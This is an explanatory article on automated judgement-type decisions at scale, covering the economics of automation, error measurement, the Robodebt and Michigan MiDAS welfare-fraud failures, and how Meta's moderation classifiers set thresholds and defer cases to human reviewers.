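# Automated judgement-type decisions at very large scale: error, bias and oversight

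## Routine operations and judgement-type decisions

Automated decision-making uses computer programs to decide individual cases, such as whether a payment goes through, a claimant receives a benefit or a post stays on a website. Governments and firms have done this since the mid-twentieth century, at first for cases in which someone could state the correct result beforehand, such as a tax bill or a bank balance. Programs that learn from examples now also decide questions on which competent people disagree, such as whether an insurance claim is fraudulent or an applicant suits a job. The largest of these systems decide billions of cases.

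A routine operation is a task whose correct output follows from rules that someone can write down in advance. A judgement-type decision places a case in a category whose boundary needs interpretation, so competent people may disagree about where the case belongs.

Computing a payroll deduction is a routine operation. Suppose the tax rules exempt the first 1,000 of monthly pay and take 20 per cent of the rest. An employee who earns 3,000 then owes 0.20 × (3,000 − 1,000) = 400. Anyone with the rules and the payslip can work this out before the program runs, and a second program can recompute it with very little computing power. If the software deducts 420, it has departed from the specification, and a reviewer can settle the matter by pointing to the rule it broke. If two payroll clerks reach different figures, at least one has made a mistake, and they can find it by checking their calculations.

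A moderator may have to decide whether the post "I know which train you take home" is a threat. Between friends who are planning to meet, it is not. From a former partner under a court order, it very probably is. From a stranger in a quarrel about football, the answer depends on the tone, the earlier exchange and how the platform interprets the word "threat". The platform can define the category in advance but cannot list the posts that belong to it. To check the moderator's decision, a second person has to read the post and its context and decide again, which takes about as much work as the original decision. A disagreement between the two does not by itself show who was wrong. Some mistakes are clear, such as overlooking the court order, but in other cases two careful people can still disagree after a full discussion.

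The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a real case of this kind. The Board is an independent body of 21 human rights experts who review moderation at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A Facebook user had posted a picture of a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with Polish text about curtains that hang themselves and a mention of spring cleaning. The user had also admitted to transphobia in their profile. Meta's automated systems missed these clues, and a list of forbidden words would be unlikely to include "curtain". Meta left the post up, but the Board overturned that decision because it read the post as violent speech advocating suicide.

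Many tasks combine routine operations with judgement. Before payroll software can calculate a worker's pay, someone has to decide whether the worker is an employee or a contractor, which people sometimes dispute in court. Problems arise when an organisation treats the whole task as arithmetic, as the Australian government did with Robodebt, a scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts and demanded money that many people did not owe.

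### The economists' account

Economists made a similar distinction to work out which tasks computers would take over from workers. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their oldest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. Much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators also met the definition. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque did not, although most adults do both easily.

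Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had described this obstacle in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." A driver cannot write out how she recognises that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, so the programmer has nothing to code. David Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox. American data on job tasks from 1960 to 1998 fitted the account well. Routine work declined from the 1970s while analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest, and the model could explain about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

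The expectation that non-routine tasks would keep resisting automation no longer holds. Autor and colleagues had qualified it, writing that such cognitive tasks do not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerization and noting in a footnote that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part. Later programs learned from examples, so nobody had to state the rule. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the example of faces, which people recognise easily but struggle to explain. A program that has processed enough images labelled with names can pick out the patterns. By 2024, when the Oversight Board reviewed the field, machines were making most content moderation decisions.

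Polanyi's paradox therefore no longer prevents people from building the system, but it still makes the output hard to check because there is no written rule to compare it with.

Agrawal and colleagues split decisions along a different seam. In their account a decision-maker chooses an action x without knowing the true state of the world, θ. A signal s, such as a fraud score, changes how likely each state is. The best action is the one that maximises

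∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s),

where F(θ | s) is the probability distribution over states given the signal, and u(x, θ) is what the action is worth in each state. Prediction improves F. Judgement, in their narrow sense, is the work of finding out u. A bank that knows a card transaction is fraudulent refuses it, and nobody has to think hard. A bank that is unsure also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Radiology has the same structure: a program may report a 33.3 per cent chance that a mass in the liver is malignant, and someone still has to weigh a needless biopsy against a missed cancer.

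*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), models how better prediction makes people less useful for finding opportunities and more useful for finding reasons not to act. Some made-up numbers illustrate this. Suppose refusing a loan is worth 6, and granting it is worth 10 if the borrower is good and 0 if bad. With even odds, granting averages 5, so the lender refuses. An employee who spots a hidden advantage worth another 5 in the good case raises the average to 7.5, and the lender grants the loan. Spotting a hidden drawback changes nothing, because the lender would refuse anyway. If a program can reliably identify good borrowers, the lender grants their loans by default, and spotting a hidden advantage no longer affects the decision. Spotting a drawback of 5 now leads the lender to refuse, because it cuts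 the payoff from 10 to 5, below the 6 from refusing.

Their use of "judgment" is narrower than "judgement-type decision" is here. They count classification as prediction, so they would have the machine decide whether a post is a threat, and judgment would cover only what to do about threats. That leaves out interpreting the category itself, which was the moderator's difficulty.

### Cheap answers and dear checks

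*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having people verify the result. It argues that the distinction between measurable and non-measurable work has replaced the one between routine and non-routine work. The two costs divide tasks into four zones, and the worrying one contains tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms have an incentive to deploy systems for these tasks without verification, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

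This model is theoretical, and its prediction of a widening gap assumes that human checking stays slow while computing gets cheaper. That assumption seems reasonable for judgement-type decisions, where the check is another judgement. Catalini and colleagues also say that the first widely adopted AI systems were concentrated in areas where people can verify an output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. But even quick checks can be impractical at very large volumes. If a person took ten seconds to check each post, a billion posts would take about 1,400 working years of 2,000 hours each.

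Checks also differ in how much they establish. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on problems from physics and biology and concluded that the effect of verification depends partly on how much work it takes compared with solving the problem. In one task, models had to find the reverse complement of a DNA sequence, which is the sequence read backwards with each letter swapped for its chemical partner. A checker can go through a proposed answer position by position, and when a model correctly rejected a wrong candidate in this task, the rejection had more effect on what the model did next than in the harder scientific tasks. Another task concerned reading frames, the stretches of DNA that can code for a protein, where a false candidate can pass several quick tests and fail only on a longer scan. Models almost never produced a correct reading frame,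 but several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones.

Payroll allows the strongest of these checks, because the whole calculation can be repeated with negligible effort. Moderation decisions mostly allow only the weakest, which is judging whether the result seems plausible. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes a related point about scientific papers, that generation produces plausible work whose reliability a verifier still has to establish. Similarly, a confident label on a post is not evidence that the label is right.

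### Counting errors

Organisations that cannot check every decision can still count errors on a set of cases by comparing the system's answers with reference labels, the answers that testers treat as correct. People have usually supplied these labels. A classifier is a program that assigns a case to a category, usually by giving it a score for how strongly it resembles members of that category. The threshold is the score above which the system acts. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give the example of a tool that must turn a 65 per cent probability of reoffending into "high risk" or "low risk", and they note that where to put the threshold is a normative question.

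The table shows invented results for 10,000 posts.

| | Reference label: threat | Reference label: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acts | 80 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 150 |
| System does not act | 20 (false negatives) | 9,830 (true negatives) | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a case the system acted on that did not qualify, and a false negative is a qualifying case it did not act on. The base rate is the share of all cases that truly qualify, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of the cases acted on that qualified, here 80 out of 150, or about 53 per cent. Recall is the share of qualifying cases that the system acted on, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent.

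Accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the reference label, is 99.1 per cent, but a program that never acted would score 99.0. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that high accuracy can be similarly misleading in the courts, where a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 per cent of the time if fewer than 5 per cent of arrestees reoffend.

The reference column for threats comes from people, whereas for payroll it would come from the tax schedule. Precision and recall for threats therefore change when the people change. If a second panel of readers labelled 30 of the 70 false positives as threats and agreed with the first panel on everything else, the same program's precision would rise to 110 out of 150, or 73 per cent, and its recall to 110 out of 130, or 85 per cent.

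### Borderline cases

Reading a cheque is non-routine by the 2003 definition, because nobody can write down the rules for deciphering handwriting. But the amount is a fact known to the person who wrote the cheque, and the amount in words provides a check on the amount in figures. Competent readers disagree only about the least legible handwriting, and they agree on what would settle the matter. So the task lacks a written procedure but requires almost no interpretation of a category, and for oversight purposes it resembles payroll. Banks can also avoid the problem by replacing cheques with electronic transfers. Autor and colleagues had noted that a machine need not do everything the worker did, and that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's job without being able to verify a signature.

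Spam filtering, by contrast, involves judgement, although some of it is routine, such as blocking every message from a listed address. People disagree about whether borderline messages, such as some newsletters, are spam, and no definition will settle those disagreements. The task is manageable because each recipient has the final say over her own inbox and can give her decision with one click.

Credit scoring involves predicting whether an applicant will default and judging whether the applicant is suitable. A lender can define default precisely, for instance as ninety days without payment, and then wait to see who defaults, so the prediction has a reference label that does not depend on anyone's reading of the case. Applicants whom the lender refused have no such label because they never had the chance to repay. Judging suitability involves deciding how much risk the lender should take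 and which facts about a person may count against them, and a repayment record does not determine either.

### Whether all judgement is only prediction

A sceptic can object that the distinction is temporary. A classifier trained on moderators' past decisions predicts what a moderator would decide, and if it predicts well enough, human judgement is no longer needed. Agrawal and colleagues define judgement as an intervention that nobody can describe, but they point out that each intervention becomes data from which a machine may learn to predict the next. The limits they see are practical: rare events provide too few examples, privacy keeps some data out of reach, and workers have little reason to train their own replacements honestly. They also grant that human judgement has biases, so using less of it might improve many decisions.

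The objection correctly describes how the machine works, and the distinction doesn't imply that people decide better. But the objection leaves out what the machine is predicting. A card transaction is either fraudulent or not, regardless of what a reviewer thought of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw the same contrast within the law between failure to appear in court, which gives a comparatively clear benchmark, and the legal correctness of an opinion, which is intrinsically difficult to measure.

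One of the Oversight Board's early cases shows how a correct prediction can produce a wrong decision. An Instagram post in Brazil explained the symptoms of breast cancer with eight photographs, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier that Meta had trained to identify nudity removed the post. The classifier had correctly detected nudity, but Meta's rules allow such images for educational or medical purposes, and the post had the words "Breast Cancer" at the top in Portuguese.

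Meta could instead train a program to predict the final ruling, including exceptions. Someone would still have to make the rulings it learns from, and a body that has to decide what "threat" covers cannot do so by predicting its own answer. Predicting ordinary moderators' decisions perfectly would not be enough either. If a program correctly predicts that three out of five trained readers will call the post about the train a threat, the platform still has to decide whether three out of five is enough to take the post down.

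## When a fixed rule is used where a judgement was needed

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who studied the system for a public inquiry, found only "relatively basic" automation, according to The New Daily (2023). The program had software faults, such as deleting income that people had already declared, but fixing them would not have removed its central error, which lay in a rule that the program followed correctly. Staff used to decide whether the evidence was good enough to conclude that the government had overpaid a particular person, and the rule replaced that decision.

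### From a discrepancy to a debt

Australian welfare payments depend on the recipient's earnings in each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported to the tax office and could give a single total for the whole year. The overview of the Royal Commission's report on Robodebt, reprinted in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department handled discrepancies before the scheme. Staff selected about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment details. The department might raise a debt only after these checks.

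The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out the automated procedure that replaced this:

1. The department took the recipient's income for the year from tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the averaged figure with what the recipient had reported for each fortnight.
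4. Where the averaged figure was higher, it invited the recipient to rebut the inference that they had under-reported.
5. If the recipient failed to do so, it demanded repayment of the benefit that it attributed to the missing income.

Suppose a casual worker earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claims benefits only when she has no work. Under a simplified benefit rule, the full payment is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. Her annual income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight.

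| Dollars per fortnight | 13 working fortnights | 13 idle fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | 100 | 100 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 400 |

She received exactly what the law allowed, but the rule produces a debt of 5,200 dollars (13 × 400). The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the debt to 5,720 dollars.

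The arithmetic in the table is correct. If another person had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and hidden it while claiming benefits for 13 fortnights, the same calculation would have found a real overpayment of 5,200 dollars. The tax record shows 26,000 dollars for both people, so the program cannot distinguish between them. Their payslips would show the difference, and it had been the compliance officer's job to obtain that kind of evidence.

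An expert who reported to the Royal Commission wrote in The Conversation that the assumption of stable earnings was unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. It was especially unlikely to hold for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The Social Security Act 1991 based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so that a person who earned little in a given fortnight would get help at that time. If Parliament had based them on annual income, dividing the year's total by 26 would have been a routine operation, and its result would have been right by definition. The worker's income in a fortnight is a fact, like the amount on a badly written cheque, but deciding whether an annual total was adequate evidence of it in her case required judgement.

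### The debts and the repayments

The department originally planned to apply the process to 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online version, according to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. It later repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion in debts. Counts of the people affected differ. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first class action settlement, found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted at least 1.763 billion dollars in debts against roughly 433,000 people (Jenkins,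 2021, *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*). The magazine Eureka Street, citing the Royal Commission's report, wrote that the scheme demanded money from 526,000 people who did not owe it.

Claimants received about 112 million dollars in 2022 under that first settlement. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, and on 4 September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars, as InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reported. The Federal Court approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027.

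### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar rule to accuse people of fraud. Its computer system, MiDAS, cost 47 million US dollars, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Government Technology reported that from October 2013 to August 2015 the system decided fraud cases, some dating back to 2007, without human backup.

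One common trigger was averaging wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a worker earns 6,500 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims unemployment benefit for the other seven. Averaging assigns her 500 dollars for every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. A fraud finding also requires intent, which wage records don't show. Someone who misread a form and someone who lied on it may have identical records, and telling them apart takes the same kind of interpretation a moderator needs to decide whether something is a threat.

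The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the program alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and that the review reversed 85 per cent of those findings. In the other 22,589 cases, the program had started the case and then referred it to an investigator, and the review reversed 44 per cent. Precision, measured against the review's decisions, was therefore about 15 per cent for the program alone and 56 per cent where an investigator took part. The 93 per cent figure that newspapers often quoted came from an earlier review of 22,427 cases.

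These percentages measure wrong findings of fraud, not of overpayment. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The gap between 85 and 44 per cent does not measure the value of an investigator, because the cases the agency referred may already have differed from the rest.

### Premise, investigation and burden of proof

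Both schemes wrongly assumed that people earn the same amount in every part of a year or quarter. Such an assumption need not lead to many wrong decisions if someone checks whether it fits each case. The Royal Commission, quoted in the law journal LSJ, said that Australian officials had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that made the result more reliable.

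Robodebt removed that investigation from most cases. Michigan kept some of it but still had poor results, apparently because staff often relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count for about half of the cases with staff involvement, in which 72 per cent of the reversals were traced to this averaging. An investigator who works from the averaged figure repeats the program's mistake, and human sign-off without real review adds little. To catch the error, someone had to get a weekly breakdown of wages from the employer, which the agency said was often difficult.

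The burden of proof determines who has to produce the evidence and who loses if nobody does. Robodebt moved that burden from the Australian department, which previously had to find out whether a debt existed, to the recipient, who now had to show that it did not and whose silence counted against them. This matters a great deal when most people do not respond, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. At that rate, for every 20,000 letters sent, the program would calculate 12,000 people's debts by averaging.

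*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* gives many reasons other than guilt why people did not reply to the department's letters. The letters concerned payments from up to five years earlier, and the department sent them to addresses or online accounts that former recipients might have abandoned. It deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people towards the website. Old payslips could be hard to obtain, because the department's website had told recipients to keep them for only six months and some employers had gone out of business. Replying could also lead to a debt, as some people logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual income without being warned that the department would then average it and raise a debt.

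The casual worker in the example would have found it particularly hard to prove that she had earned nothing in the idle half of the year, because no employer issues a payslip for a fortnight without work. She would have needed the payslips from the working half to show that she had earned the whole 26,000 dollars then.

Michigan's review shows how much the outcome can depend on the default used when evidence is missing. The agency reversed fraud findings based on quarterly average wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some claimants had probably worked in the weeks in question and were cleared because their employer did not reply, so part of the reversal rate reflects missing evidence and does not establish innocence. Before the review, however, the same lack of evidence had led to fraud penalties. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where the tax authority wrongly accused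 thousands of parents of fraud, group bias added to the harm.

### Whether automation was to blame

In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at the university, blamed the failure on people's poor judgement about what the machine could do, not on the machine itself. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following March did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change.

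The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing that proposal. It found that another, Serena Wilson, had in 2017 intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the program's business rules accurately captured the legal requirements, and ministers cited his report to defend the scheme.

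In Michigan, too, the MiDAS software carried out choices that people had made. The state tightened eligibility in 2011, and by 2019 the share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits had fallen from 40 to 27 per cent. Steve Gray, who exposed flaws in MiDAS before he became director of the state's unemployment agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low rate "was baked into the system".

The reply is right that averaging incomes caused the error, since a clerk with a calculator could have done the same and reached the same false debts. But the error could not have reached hundreds of thousands of people without automation. The Australian department had reviewed about 20,000 files a year; from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. If an officer had spent two hours on each, the work would have needed 1,000 officers on 40-hour weeks. The planned savings depended on avoiding that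 expense, so the department could not have kept the old investigation and still reached the volume it wanted. According to Information Age, the Royal Commission concluded that automation and the removal of human intervention were a key factor in the harm.

The debts were issued so quickly that there was little time to notice the mistake. Newspapers were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts in December 2016 and January 2017, only a few months after the full launch. By the end of January, the number of people with averaged debts was almost five times the number of files that staff had once reviewed in a year.

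Low cost also changes which accusations are worth making. An agency gains money from pursuing a case when

p × r > c,

where p is the chance that the person pays, r is the amount they pay and c is the agency's cost. Suppose people who pay hand over 1,000 dollars on average. If an investigation costs 400 dollars, at least four in ten must pay for the agency to break even, so it will choose cases with strong evidence. If an automatic letter costs 2 dollars, one in 500 is enough. Whether the person owes the money does not enter the formula except through p, and some people pay debts they do not owe because they cannot prove otherwise. The hours that a wrongly accused person spends looking for old payslips do not enter c at all.

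Later stages of Robodebt were also cheap per case. Three debt collection companies received 11.6 million Australian dollars for pursuing nearly 300,000 debts, or about 39 dollars per debt, according to figures in The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023). But the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries, and refunds followed. Overall, the government had expected to save 1.7 billion dollars, but Eureka Street reports that the scheme cost it 565.2 million.

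The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. Publication would have been a strong safeguard against this error, since anyone who knew how casual work is paid could have spotted the averaging step. Terry Carney, a legal scholar whose criticism of averaging helped prompt an outside legal opinion in 2018, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms as a whole protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such systems.

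## How a classifier makes the decision

Outsiders could have checked Robodebt's averaging rule, which fitted into one sentence. They can't check a classifier that learns from examples in the same way, because it converts a post into a score using millions or billions of numbers that training software has set. An outside expert would learn very little from those numbers if they were published. But outsiders can still examine the choices people make about the wording of the policy, the labels on the examples, the threshold and the penalty.

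### From policy to penalty

A platform needs a written policy on threats before a program can decide whether to remove the post "I know which train you take home". The post would probably stay up under a policy that bans statements of intent to harm someone, because it states no intent, but it might have to come down under one that bans statements that would make a reasonable person fear for their safety. A moderator interprets such wording case by case. When a program applies it, the policy team settles thousands of doubtful cases by choosing a phrase, usually without having read any of them.

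Engineers traditionally turn the policy into a program using labelled examples. People read many posts and mark each one as a threat or not, and training software adjusts the classifier until its scores come close to the labels. Engineers can now also give the policy and a post to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and ask it whether the post breaks the policy. Changes to the policy's wording then take effect without a new round of labelling. Engineers still need labels to test whether the model applies the policy as its writers intended, and often to train it too. Meta's moderation models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

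Both kinds of program can produce a score between 0 and 1, based only on the information engineers give them. The friend, the former partner and the stranger all get the same score if the program receives only the words about the train, however well it was trained. If one in twenty people who post that sentence mean it as a threat, the most accurate score the program can give each of them is 0.05. The Robodebt program had the same limitation with annual incomes.

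The system then acts on posts that score above a threshold. It may remove a post, show it to fewer people or cover it with a warning screen. Meta's classifiers also take into account how severe the violation would be and how widely the post is spreading, according to the Oversight Board. An account's record of violations can also lead to posting restrictions. The Board warns that automated systems work so quickly that an account can accumulate enough violations to be disabled.

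### Disagreement among labellers

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), whose members do this kind of work, considers trained moderators the most reliable source of labels. User reports are less reliable, partly because some people report innocent accounts to harass them. But even the most knowledgeable labellers sometimes have to make a judgement call because it is unclear how the policy applies.

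This limits what training can achieve. Suppose three in five trained readers would call the post about the train a threat, and the training data contain many similar posts, each labelled by one person. The labels will conflict, and the score that fits them best is about 0.6. A blurred photograph of what may be a gun could also score 0.6. A sharper picture would resolve that uncertainty, but more detail in the post would not resolve a disagreement over what "threat" means. The platform cannot tell from the score alone which problem it has.

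The score a program can reach in testing is limited for the same reason. If all readers agreed on 80 per cent of the posts in a test set and split 60 to 40 on the rest, and one reader labelled each post, a program that always gave the majority's answer would match all the labels on the clear posts and 60 per cent of the others, or 92 per cent overall. No program could reliably do better without knowing which reader had labelled which post. The other 8 per cent would be counted as the program's errors, although they come from disagreement among the readers.

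Adding readers removes accidental errors more effectively than it removes disagreement. When Meta measures the precision of its enforcement, it may have two readers label a case and call in a third if they differ. If the right answer is clear and each reader independently makes an error 5 per cent of the time, this procedure gives a wrong label in about 0.7 per cent of cases. If readers split 60 to 40 on a post, a new set of three would still record the minority view about 35 per cent of the time.

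Changing the labellers' instructions can also shift the results. Meta regularly estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content, by having people label a sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11 per cent, compared with 0.06–0.07 per cent previously. The company attributed this apparent rise of about half to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. Meta also plans to use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so automation would be part of the measurement as well as the decisions.

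### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a post violates the policy. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a wrongful removal, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a missed violation. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Leaving the post up costs p × C_FN on average. Removal is the cheaper choice when

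(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful removal counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed violation as 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. If a wrongful removal counts as 9 and a missed violation as 1, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. The table applies both sets of values to a post with a 30 per cent chance of being a violation.

| Cost of wrongful removal | Cost of missed violation | Average cost of removing | Average cost of leaving up | Cheaper choice |
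|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | Remove |
| 9 | 1 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | Leave up |

The classifier gives the same score in both rows, so the outcome depends entirely on how bad the operator considers each mistake. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.2 accepts that four out of five posts removed at exactly that score break no rules.

The penalty affects the threshold too. Wrongly covering a post with a warning screen does less harm than wrongly deleting it, so an operator can reasonably set a lower threshold for the screen.

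The formula works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the posts with a score of 0.3 are violations. Raw scores are often not calibrated. If only 60 per cent of the posts scoring 0.9 are violations, an operator who expects one wrongful removal in ten at that score will get four. Engineers can rescale the scores by comparing them with labels on new cases, but any disagreement among the labellers will affect the rescaled scores.

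The operator decides how much weight to give wrongful bans and missed threats, but other people bear much of the harm. A wrongly banned shop owner loses customers, and the target of a missed threat is left to deal with it. The operator itself pays for staff, fines and lost advertising, so it has most reason to count those costs.

Fines for missed violations can greatly lower the threshold for removing a post. Germany's NetzDG law of 2017, since replaced by other rules, required platforms to delete "obviously illegal" posts within 24 hours of a report, and TSPA noted that this created a risk of significant fines for leaving such posts up. If a wrongful removal costs an operator 9 and a missed violation costs 1, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Adding an expected fine of 35 for each missed violation lowers it to 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2, for the same posts and classifier.

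During the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its classifier thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. The Oversight Board found that this made Meta less likely to miss violations but also led it to remove a great deal of permitted content. In one case, Meta removed a video of a strike in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review.

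In 2025 Meta became more cautious about removing posts, after Mark Zuckerberg concluded that the company was censoring too much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) linked its progress in reducing mistakes to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* reported that proactive detection of bullying and harassment had fallen by 20 per cent, and argued that users were seeing more harmful posts as a result. A fall in detections does not measure how much bullying remained, but a more cautious system would be expected to make fewer wrongful removals and miss more violations.

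### Sending cases to a person or a larger model

Operators can set two thresholds and pass cases that score between them to a person, which is called deferral. In an example from TSPA, a platform automatically removes posts scoring above 0.99, queues those between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review, and leaves up those below 0.8.

The cost rule extends to this arrangement. Suppose a review costs R and the reviewer always decides correctly. Automatic removal has a lower expected cost than review when (1 − p) × C_FP < R, or p > 1 − R/C_FP. Leaving the post alone has a lower expected cost than review when p × C_FN < R, or p < R/C_FN. Cases with p between those two values should go to a person.

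If a review counts as a loss of 1, thresholds of 0.99 and 0.8 are right when a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 100 and a missed violation as a loss of 1.25, a ratio of 80 to 1. Few platforms would defend that ratio for hate speech. A more likely reason for setting the lower threshold as high as 0.8 is that reviewers have no time for the posts below it. TSPA lists review capacity among the considerations that determine thresholds.

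A cascade reduces computing costs by running a cheap model on every post and a more expensive one only on the posts that the cheap model selects. Suppose a small classifier costs 0.001 cents a post and a large language model costs 0.1 cents. Running the large model on a billion posts would cost 1 million dollars. Running the small one on all of them would cost 10,000 dollars, and if it sent 2 per cent to the large model, that would add 20,000 dollars. The total would be 30,000 dollars, or 3 per cent of the cost of running the large model on everything.

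The cascade achieves this saving but lowers recall. If the small model passes on 90 per cent of the violations and the large one catches 95 per cent of those it receives, the cascade finds 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. A better large model can prevent wrongful removals among the posts it receives, but it cannot catch a violation that the small model did not pass on. The small model could miss a post like the Polish one about curtains that hang themselves, because little in it resembles an ordinary threat.

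Meta employees who spoke to The Guardian described a mixture of large language models and older algorithms that filter and classify content, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). One of them said that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the company ranks and classifies posts, which makes the reasons for some decisions very hard to find.

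### The breast cancer posts

The Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms shows why a well-chosen threshold may not be enough. The classifier was estimating the probability of nudity, while Meta's policy required the probability of a violation, which is

P(violation) = P(nudity) × P(no exception applies, given nudity).

Suppose the photographs scored 0.98 for nudity, and that only 5 per cent of images with "Breast Cancer" written across the top fall outside the health exception. The probability of a violation is then 0.98 × 0.05, or about 0.05. A system that uses 0.98 in the cost rule will remove the post at almost any threshold. A more accurate nudity detector would not prevent this, because it would score the photographs even higher.

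Meta removed the post in October 2020, during the "Pink October" awareness campaign, and restored it in December, after the Oversight Board took the case. In the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Meta admitted the mistake but argued that it did not matter whether a program or a person had made it. The Board examined the method anyway and found that relying solely on automation with a limited ability to interpret context removes too much permitted speech. It also found that the mistake pointed to a lack of proper human oversight. It recommended better detection of text on images, regular audits of automated removals, and human review on appeal.

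Meta improved the text detection in July 2021 and developed a classifier for health content. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, these changes helped send 2,500 additional posts to human reviewers in the 30 days to 27 March 2023, all of which its systems would previously have removed. The changes therefore leave the decision to a person when the system finds signs of a medical context. The figure does not show how many of the 2,500 posts the reviewers allowed.

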